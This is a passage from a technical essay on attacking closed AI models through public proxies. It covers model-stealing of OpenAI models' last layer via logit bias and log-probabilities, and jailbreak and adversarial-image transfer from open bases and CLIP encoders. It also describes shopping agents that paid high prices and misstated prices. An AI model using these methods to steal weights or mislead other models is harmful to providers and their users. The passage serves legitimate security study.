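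Unlikely tokens would still have been missing from the answer. But OpenAI and Google also offered a setting called logit bias, which lets developers encourage or discourage particular words by adding a chosen amount to their tokens' scores. An outsider could use it to push unlikely tokens into the returned list, read their log-probabilities and subtract the known bias, repeating this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

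### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the width of five of its models and recovered the full last layer of two, Ada and Babbage. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
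| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The two complete recoveries cost $16 together. The often-quoted estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the Instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the layers marked as estimates, to keep those weights secure, and they withheld two of the widths at OpenAI's request. Ada and Babbage were small, old models that OpenAI had already retired when the results came out.

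The recovery has a mathematical limit. In the five-token example, suppose someone doubled the first weight of every token and halved the first number in every h. Each score would stay the same, so no set of scores could reveal which version the provider uses. More generally, for any invertible d × d table G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

The method therefore returns WG for some unknown G, and researchers describe the layer as known "up to symmetries". For Ada, G contains 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, or about a million. Carlini and colleagues checked their results against the true weights, using the G that gave the best fit. The typical remaining error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. In their tests on public models, random weights had an error of about 0.02.

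### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness at about the same time and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless estimated the width at 4,096. They argued that widths are traditionally powers of two and that faulty outputs could only have made the count too high. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. The argument about faulty outputs is sound, but the one about powers of two is weak, because Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the first LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports an upper limit of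 about 4,650, and 4,096 is a plausible guess below it. The figure that Carlini and colleagues withheld might have settled the question, although they measured other versions of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues guessed from the width, which was itself a guess, that about 7 billion weights are active when the model runs, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are that size. They add that the total number of weights could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parts for each token, as many large models do.

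### What the last layer does not reveal

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the last layer of the 65-billion-weight version has 8,192 × 32,000, or about 262 million, weights, which is 0.4% of the total. The method cannot continue to the layer before it, because the calculations there are not linear and the argument about rank no longer applies.

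A recovered last layer therefore can't replace a proxy model. It shows how the scores would change if h changed, but not how h changes when someone edits the prompt. An outsider needs both to prepare an adversarial input from gradients. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and left open whether this kind of theft is more dangerous than training an imitation on a model's answers.

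If the rest of the model is public, however, the outsider can calculate h for every prompt, which removes the ambiguity about G. Carlini and colleagues cite Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021), who extracted a private last layer on top of a public model. In the five-token example, an outsider who knows that h is (1, 2) for prompt A and (3, 1) for prompt B can work out the weights of token 4 from its scores, 4 and 7, because only the weights 2 and 1 produce both scores. A provider that adds a secret last layer to an unchanged public model can therefore expose the whole model if its interface reveals the scores.

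The scores can also show which public model a provider is using. Each model's W confines its lists of scores to a d-dimensional set, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to share a set. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of public models saved at many points during training. An output from one version fitted that version's set and none of the others they compared, including those saved just before and after it.

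Finlayson and colleagues propose the test as a way for auditors to catch companies that resell an open model against its licence, even if they add a hidden prompt. An attacker could use the same test to look for a proxy. A match shows that the last layer is the same, although the provider may have retrained earlier layers. Slight retraining of the last layer is enough to cause a mismatch, so a mismatch proves little.

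### How providers changed their interfaces

In a plain-language post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team explains that it discovered the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. The team notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

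The restriction means the attack requires more queries, but doesn't prevent it. An outsider who can set only logit biases can adjust them until one token overtakes another, then infer the scores from the biases required. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when log-probabilities were also available.

Finlayson and colleagues found a shortcut that weakens this protection further. Once someone has collected d independent full outputs from a model, d scores from any later output are enough to calculate the rest, just as two scores determined column C in the example. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, they estimate that this reduces the queries needed per output from 25,000 to about 800. The first set of outputs takes many queries to collect, but whoever collects it can publish it for others to use.

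Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but developers would have lost a tool for blocking words and controlling what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve part of that use. They also showed that a provider can disguise a model's width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. They made GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

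### What the main interfaces return in 2026

Anthropic's interface for developers switching from OpenAI still returns no log-probabilities. It ignores requests for them, along with any logit bias a developer sets, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Google expanded access to log-probabilities and then withdrew it for newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, to help developers see why the model chose one word over another. In 2026, developers reported that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 and 3.1 had begun to fail (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). Another developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a fault or a decision (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the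 service was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, part of its interface reference, says that the available settings differ between models, especially for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. GPT-4o returned log-probabilities, but OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. Developers who moved to GPT-5 lost access to log-probabilities. One developer's tests, reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had recommended against offering the two together.

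Some later OpenAI models return log-probabilities again. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained them for the tokens that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced. Requests for two or more alternatives at each position caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This looks more like a fault than a policy, and one developer later received 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Several of these tests had reasoning switched off, which is the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*.

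Twenty log-probabilities per token are much less useful for recovering the last layer if the outsider cannot set a logit bias. The outsider then sees scores only for the most likely tokens, which change from prompt to prompt, but calculating the rank requires scores for the same tokens every time.

Security may not be the reason for all these changes. The reply on Google's forum gave no reason, and OpenAI's reference presents the differences as a matter of which settings each model supports. Whatever the reason, the restrictions hurt ordinary users. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust a model's answers. After moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove that check and asked what could replace it.

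## Cursor's Composer 2, a closed model built on public weights

Even if a provider keeps all of a model's weights secret, outsiders have access to a close relative of the model if the provider built it from weights that anyone can download. Anysphere, the US company behind the coding tool Cursor, built Composer 2 this way. Composer 2 is available only through Cursor's own products, but it is based on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026.

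### How the base became known

Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model on 19 March 2026. It charged $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In the announcement, Cursor mentioned further training of a base model but did not say which one, as the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anysphere the following month.

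A developer known as Fynn found the base model's name within hours by passing Cursor's network traffic through a debugging server, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The model identifier in an outgoing request contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl", in which "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again. The Decoder credits employees of Kimi with the discovery, but the committees' letter, like VentureBeat, attributes it to an independent developer.

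Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the base within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Robinson also said that about a quarter of the work came from the base, but accounts differ on what he was measuring. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that it was a quarter of the total computing power used to build Composer 2, while The Decoder reports that it was a quarter of the pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If the newsletter is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used on the base.

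The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The team had compared several public models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on how well they knew code and kept track of many edits to a file. Anyone who knew only that Composer 2 was built on a strong public model could have drawn up a similar shortlist.

Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same base, so what outsiders had learned about Composer 2 remained useful. Cursor trained the newer model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor may not use Kimi for much longer. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor has told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

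### How common such products are

Composer 2 is one of three company cases in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published in November 2026. In a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Outsiders can download the models Airbnb started from, but not the versions it runs.

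DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. If a company deploys such a model unchanged, an outsider who identifies it has an exact proxy for it, as in the check-reading experiment.

A wrong answer from one of these models does not have to lead to a wrong action. DoorDash said it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The simple check-reading pipeline lacked later safeguards of this kind.

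Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees also approached at least two of the companies because of information that was already public. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen as "fast and cheap" and Cursor had confirmed its use of Kimi before the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April.

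OpenRouter, a US service that passes requests to many models, provides a broader figure. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren points out that this excludes companies that run the models on private infrastructure. But the figure could also overstate open-weight models' share across the economy, because developers who use such a service may be unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model. It also mostly covers public models that customers choose by name, not closed models built from them.

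The committees counted only Chinese models, so products built on American or European open weights are missing too. They concluded that Chinese models are already widely used but that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Among other remedies, they proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product.

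Their main concerns are dependence on China and flaws that ordinary security tests may miss. Uren finds the discussion of specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. The risk from proxies is more specific. It depends on whether outsiders can download a model that makes the same mistakes as the closed one, regardless of the base model's country of origin.

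### What a known base gives an outsider

Someone who knows the base model usually knows the closed model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged and what calculations they perform. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks, so it uses only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the same two figures for Composer 2.

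The outsider probably also has the right tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens. Providers normally keep the base model's tokenizer because the model has already learned a set of weights for each token. Sharing a tokenizer matters for transfer because an altered word might otherwise be one token in one model and three in the other, and the two models would then process it quite differently.

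The starting weights are the most valuable part, because they let the outsider compute gradients. How useful those gradients remain depends on how much further training changes their direction. Suppose that, for a particular input, training adds a change to the base's gradient that is at right angles to it and r times as long. The cosine between the old gradient and the new one is then

cos θ = 1 / √(1 + r²)

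As the first section explained, this cosine is approximately the share of the full-access damage that an outsider can still do with a proxy.

| Length of the change, relative to the base's gradient (r) | Share of the damage that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 1.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 32% |

A change as long as the original gradient would still leave 71% of the damage. In the example with 100 weights, where the answer flipped at a cosine of 0.5, the change would have to be about 1.7 times as long as the original gradient to stop the attack.

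The right angle is an assumption. Random changes to a long list of numbers are nearly always close to a right angle from the original list, but training is not random. If training shifted the gradient against its old direction, the proxy would become less useful faster. The formula is also only a rough guide for language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. An outsider has to use the gradients to pick promising replacement words and then test them on the proxy.

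Kimi K2.5's size is a practical obstacle. At one byte per weight, the model takes up more than a terabyte of memory, and computing gradients takes more. An outsider would have to rent powerful servers, whereas the public models in the check-reading experiment were small.

Even an exact copy of the weights might behave differently from the product. Cursor found that small numerical differences between its training software and the software that ran the model could send a token to different experts, and it had to correct for this during training. An outsider's copy could differ in the same way, and further training may change the router's choices more than these numerical differences do.

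### What Cursor's training changed

Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large dataset, most of it code. It did most of this on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000, and finished with a short round of training on selected coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks with the same tools that Cursor's users have and received rewards for good results. Other rewards covered coding style, communication and proper tool use. This phase could change any of the model's weights.

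Cursor also added new layers that predict several tokens ahead. Models with such layers check the predictions before using them, so the layers mainly increase speed, and an outsider loses little by not having them.

The training greatly improved the model's performance on Cursor's own tasks. The scores below are percentages and come from tests with Cursor's own software.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Difference |
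|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, tasks from Cursor's engineers | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks in a command line | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, repairs to public code | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

The Cursor team describes the two models' results on SWE-bench Multilingual as similar. They are similar if the comparison uses the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, but not if both models run in Cursor's software.

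Composer 2's higher scores do not show that it and Kimi K2.5 fail on different inputs. Composer 2 could solve many more tasks and still be misled by the same altered text. A model could also improve only slightly and yet fail on different inputs, since a modest gain in performance can come with large internal changes.

Robinson's figure of a quarter does not settle how far Composer 2's weights are from Kimi K2.5's either, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate attempts at tasks, which by itself changes no weights. Cursor's report suggests that each training step changed the weights only slightly. After each step, the team sent the differences between the old and new weights to the servers that ran the model, and these compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. But the differences accumulate over many steps, and continued pretraining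 had already changed the weights before reinforcement learning began, so the total difference between the two models could be much larger.

### Experiments with a base and its descendants

*One Leak Away* (2025) examines this situation for language models. The attacker has a pretrained model's weights but can only query the versions that others have fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose. The attacker uses the weights to prepare jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. These jailbreaks transferred best to versions fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The ones that transferred also produced a recognisable pattern in the values the pretrained model computes internally, which suggests that the weakness was present before fine-tuning.

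This is good evidence that descendants can inherit weaknesses, but it does not give a success rate for Composer 2. Cursor's training was probably much more extensive than the fine-tuning in a typical academic experiment. Making a chatbot answer a forbidden question is also a different task from making a coding agent write a particular faulty change.

Mamede and colleagues found a similar result with deepfake detectors. Under one of their two methods, shared pretraining made attacks considerably more likely to transfer, but most attempts still failed.

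The idea is older than current language models. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Bolun Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studied image classifiers that companies build by taking a public "teacher" model and retraining part of it as a "student". The attack altered an image until one of the teacher's inner layers produced nearly the same numbers for it as for an image of another person or object. If the student had kept the teacher's layers up to that point, its remaining layers received nearly the same input for both images and were likely to classify them the same way. Against students with only the last layer retrained, targeted attacks on face and iris recognition succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack was much less effective against students with more layers retrained.

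Composer 2 resembles the students that retrained everything, because Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all the weights. However, a large language model may keep much of what its base model learned even when every weight has changed slightly.

No published test appears to cover Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2. Outsiders can download the closed model's starting point, which makes an attack easier, but this does not show that anyone has used Kimi K2.5 to mislead Composer 2 or that an attempt would succeed.

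A success rate would be useful only with other results to compare it to. With Cursor's permission, researchers could prepare one set of altered inputs on Kimi K2.5 and another on an unrelated public model of similar ability, such as GLM-5, and try both on Composer 2. If the two sets worked equally well, the shared base would have added nothing. The researchers would also have to count how often Composer 2 made the same mistakes on unaltered inputs.

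The number of related public models could increase the risk. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). An outsider could prepare inputs on several models derived from the same base, rather than on the base alone. Inputs that mislead all of them are more likely to exploit a weakness that survives further training, although this too would need testing on each closed product.

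### How outsiders can test where a model came from

Developers were already guessing at the origins of Composer 2's predecessors before Cursor confirmed anything about Composer 2 itself. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* collects some of their evidence. One user found that the first Composer had switched its visible reasoning to Chinese, and another noted that the model used the same tokenizer as DeepSeek's models. A developer also reportedly got Cognition's coding model, SWE-1.5, to output a statement that it was built on GLM.

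A matching tokenizer narrows the list of candidates, but unrelated models can share one. Reasoning in Chinese could come from later training data. A model's statement about its own origin is weak evidence, because models sometimes repeat names from their training text.

Statistical tests look for similarities across many answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only query access. The tester sends the same prompts to the closed model and the suspected base and counts how often they choose the same next token. Any two competent models will often agree, so the tester also measures how often the closed model agrees with several unrelated models. The suspected base counts as the ancestor only if it agrees with the closed model significantly more often than every unrelated model does.

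Suppose the closed model agrees with the suspected base on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 450. If the true rates were equal, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 15 points is nearly seven times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 20 prompts, the typical gap would be about 16 points, so chance could easily produce a 15-point gap.

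Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Of the models it identified as descendants of the suspected base, 90–95% really were (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (recall).

The precision would be lower in a broad search. Suppose a hypothetical test finds 85% of true descendants and wrongly flags 7% of unrelated models. Among 500 descendants and 500 unrelated models, it would flag 425 correctly and 35 wrongly, a precision of 92%. Among 10 descendants and 990 unrelated models, it would flag 8 or 9 correctly and about 69 wrongly, a precision of about 11%. The test is therefore more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for comparing every product with every public model.

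Composer 2 would also be harder to test than the models in that experiment. It is about 260 times as large as the largest of them. Cursor adds its own instructions, tool descriptions and details of recent files to each request, so an outsider using the product cannot give Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 exactly the same prompt. The difference in prompts could reduce the agreement even between a model and its true base.

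Fingerprinting methods can work better when a model has hidden instructions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) distinguished 42 known model versions with an accuracy above 95%, using as few as eight carefully chosen questions. Establishing a privately trained model's descent is harder than recognising a known version, because the model is not among the known versions and its nearest match might be its base or merely a model with a similar style.

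The last-layer test that Finlayson and colleagues proposed would not help much here either, because Cursor's training updated that layer along with the rest.

Similar answers can also come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The House committees allege that Moonshot and other Chinese companies did this to American models on a large scale. A statistical test might then find a resemblance between two models that share no weights, and someone who relied on it to enforce a licence would make a false accusation. This matters less to an attacker, because a model trained to imitate the target may be a useful proxy even if the two share no weights. The attacker can also skip the test and prepare inputs on each of the few public models that a provider is likely to have used.

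## Closed multimodal models tested through public image encoders

Composer 2 had one public ancestor that outsiders could identify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of the image-processing parts of their current models, so outsiders cannot search for an ancestor in the same way. Several research teams have attacked these models without that knowledge by altering pictures until public image encoders misread them, then sending the pictures to the closed models. Most of the encoders are versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Reported success rates range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how many proxies the researchers used and what they counted as a success.

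### How a multimodal model reads a picture

A multimodal model usually contains an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. For example, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The language model processes these lists together with the tokens of the user's question and writes an answer.

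The component that outsiders approximate therefore comes first in the chain. In the check-reading system, the outsider had copied the final stage, and a hidden cropping model stood between that stage and the photograph. Here only simple steps such as resizing usually come before the encoder, so most of an alteration should reach it. The language model behind the encoder is hidden, but the outsider can often ignore it. If the encoder turns a picture of a car into the numbers typical of a cat, the language model will write about a cat.

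Extra reasoning offers little protection against these attacks. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning, and the success rates differed by less than three percentage points. This may be because the models misread the image before they start reasoning about it.

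The order also limits what an attacker can achieve. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an attack can produce only answers that the model would give about some other picture. In one example, people see a headline about a billionaire's death, while the model processes the image as a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked who had died, Grok rejected the story because it found no corroboration. It did name Musk when asked only who was in the picture, which could lead a reader who saw the headline to conclude falsely that he had died.

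### CLIP and the likeness between encoders

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Each training batch contains N pictures and their N matching texts, giving N × N possible pairs. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that training raises the cosine similarity between the two lists in each of the N true pairs and lowers it in the other N² − N. With four pictures, there are 4 true pairs and 12 false ones. After training, a photograph of a cat has numbers similar to those for the words "a cat on a sofa", and so to those for other photographs of cats.

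An outsider can exploit this arrangement. Let f be a public encoder, x the original picture and t a picture of whatever the closed model should perceive instead. The outsider looks for a small alteration δ that makes

cosine similarity of f(x + δ) and f(t)

as high as possible. Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255, and most of the experiments below let it change by at most 8 or 16 steps. The attack works only if the closed model's own encoder also treats x + δ as something like t.

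*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers one reason to expect that. It argues that separately trained networks are coming to represent data in similar ways. Two encoders may produce quite different numbers for the same picture, yet both place a van closer to a car than to a cat. Huh and colleagues found that these relative distances become more alike as models get larger, and suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical description of reality.

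*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to and that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. The models may converge simply because they share designs and training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) supports this for language models. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so part of the similarity came from the design alone. In simulated control tasks, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found that systems using transformer-based image encoders grew more alike during training, while one using a ResNet, an older design, did not follow this trend.

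If image encoders are similar because they share designs and data, a provider can reduce the similarity by choosing different designs and data. It can do much less if all good encoders converge toward the same representation of the world. Neither explanation guarantees that attacks will transfer, because two encoders can represent ordinary images similarly and still have poorly aligned gradients.

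### Shopping agents that ignored the price

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested whether a merchant could make a shopping agent buy an expensive product by altering only that product's picture. They built 200 simulated shopping pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each page showed a cheap item ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). The model received a screenshot and an instruction to buy the cheapest item, and replied with the position it would click. An attack succeeded if the model chose the expensive item. With unaltered pictures, the closed models chose the expensive item on 2% of pages.

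The proxies were complete open-weight multimodal models rather than encoders alone. The alteration left the printed price unchanged but moved the encoder's representation of the product towards those of plain, low-cost goods. It also raised the probability that the proxy would click on the product. Qian and Kang then varied the proxies and measured the effect on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Proxies | Success on GPT-4o |
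|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| The same two and MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| The same three and InternVL | 45% |

Pictures prepared jointly on both proxies succeeded on 41% of pages. If the merchant had instead prepared one picture on each proxy and tried both, at most 13% + 16% = 29% of pages could have succeeded, even if the two never succeeded on the same page. The jointly prepared pictures must therefore have worked on some pages where neither separate picture did. The later gains, to 43% and 45%, are less certain because both figures fall within the 95% interval around 41%, which is about 34–48% with 200 pages.

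Other closed models from 2024 gave similar results. Using the pair instead of Qwen-VL alone raised the success rate from 11% to 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 9% to 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A visible "Best Deal" label worked on GPT-4o 19% of the time and a fake pop-up 22%, so an outsider with a single proxy would have done better with either of these crude tricks.

Qian and Kang also read the explanations that agents gave in successful attacks. In 45% of the ones they inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but described the product as a basic model or good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it assigned a neighbouring product's price to the item. Qian and Kang acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect what caused the choice.

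They call all their success rates descriptive. The test was easier for the attacker than a real shop would be, because they assumed that the merchant knows where the product will appear on the page. The model also made only one choice, with no later step, such as a checkout page, where it might notice the price.

### Why several proxies do better than one

When an outsider averages the gradients of several proxies, the average keeps what the proxies' gradients have in common with those of other models and largely cancels out what is specific to each proxy.

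Suppose that each model's peculiar part is as long as the shared part, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. If the target is built the same way, the cosine between its gradient and the average over T proxies is

cos θ = 1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/T))

| Proxies (T) | Share of the full-access damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 12 | 68% |
| Unlimited | 71% |

The second proxy adds eight points, while the fifth through twelfth together add five. Adding more proxies can never achieve more than 71% of the full-access damage, because none of them contains the part unique to the target. A small gain in this table can still change many outcomes. If most pictures needed 55% of the full-access damage before the answer changed, one proxy would usually fail and two would usually succeed.

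Real gradients are less tidy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used between 1 and 64 public image classifiers as proxies. With a common method, the gradients conflicted more and more as the number grew, until they nearly cancelled out altogether. With methods that favour directions the proxies agree on, the success rate followed

success rate = α × log T + C

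where α depends on the target and C on conditions such as the chosen wrong answer. Under this formula, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 proxies to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two, and the rise has to stop before 100%. A provider cannot read much comfort into the slowdown, because public encoders are plentiful. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) keeps the cost down by choosing a few suitable proxies from a larger pool at each step of the calculation.

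Encoder diversity also matters more on recent models than the shopping results alone suggest. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, their success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

### What different studies count as a success

The highest success rates come from studies that ask a model to describe a picture. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches the altered picture to the target picture piece by piece as well as overall. The closed model described both pictures, and another AI model scored how similar the descriptions were, with any score above 0.3 counting as a success. By that measure, M-Attack misled GPT-4o on 95 of 100 pictures.

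Li, Zhao and colleagues also chose several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in GPT-4o's description of the altered picture. At least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, more than half matched in 54%, and all of them matched in 13%. The success rate for the same pictures is therefore 95% or 13%, depending on how success is measured. The higher figure is relevant if any serious misdescription does harm, while the lower one is a better guide for attacks that need every detail to be right, such as the check-reading attack, although this test did not cover exact amounts of money.

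When Li, Zhao and colleagues reduced the allowed alteration from 16 steps to 4, the success rate fell from 95% to 26% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The table below compares the main results. All of them come from attacks with several proxies.

| Study | Success rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o 52–99%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42–91%, depending on the object | The description mentions the chosen object |
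| Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.5 95%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Similarity to the target's description above 0.3 |
| Qian and Kang, 2026 | GPT-4o 41%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35% | The model clicks on the expensive item |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 44.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8% | Similarity to the target's description above 0.5 |

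In Liu and colleagues' test, "cat" was the easiest object to insert and "car" the hardest. The table gives their results with changes of up to 16 steps allowed. When the limit was 8 steps, as in the shopping test, the rates on GPT-4o fell to between 22% and 58%.

Yuan and colleagues reran M-Attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with the stricter threshold of 0.5. It succeeded on 23.4% of pairs against GPT-5.4 and 49.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 95%, which could be due to the newer model, the stricter threshold or both. Anthropic's rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the threshold can't explain that, because a stricter one can only lower the rate. Anthropic's newer model therefore seems easier to mislead in this way than its older one, although the two studies used different sets of pictures. A low rate on one version of a closed model is thus weak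 evidence that the rate will be low on the next version.

In the same study, Yuan and colleagues tried four older methods on six closed models, and none succeeded on more than 1 of 100 pictures. One of these methods, AnyAttack, had reached a 42% success rate on GPT-4o in Li, Zhao and colleagues' test. Li, Zhao and colleagues also found that failed attacks could still affect the answer. When three older methods failed, GPT-4o gave a vague description, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6–21% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 did so in 45–76%.

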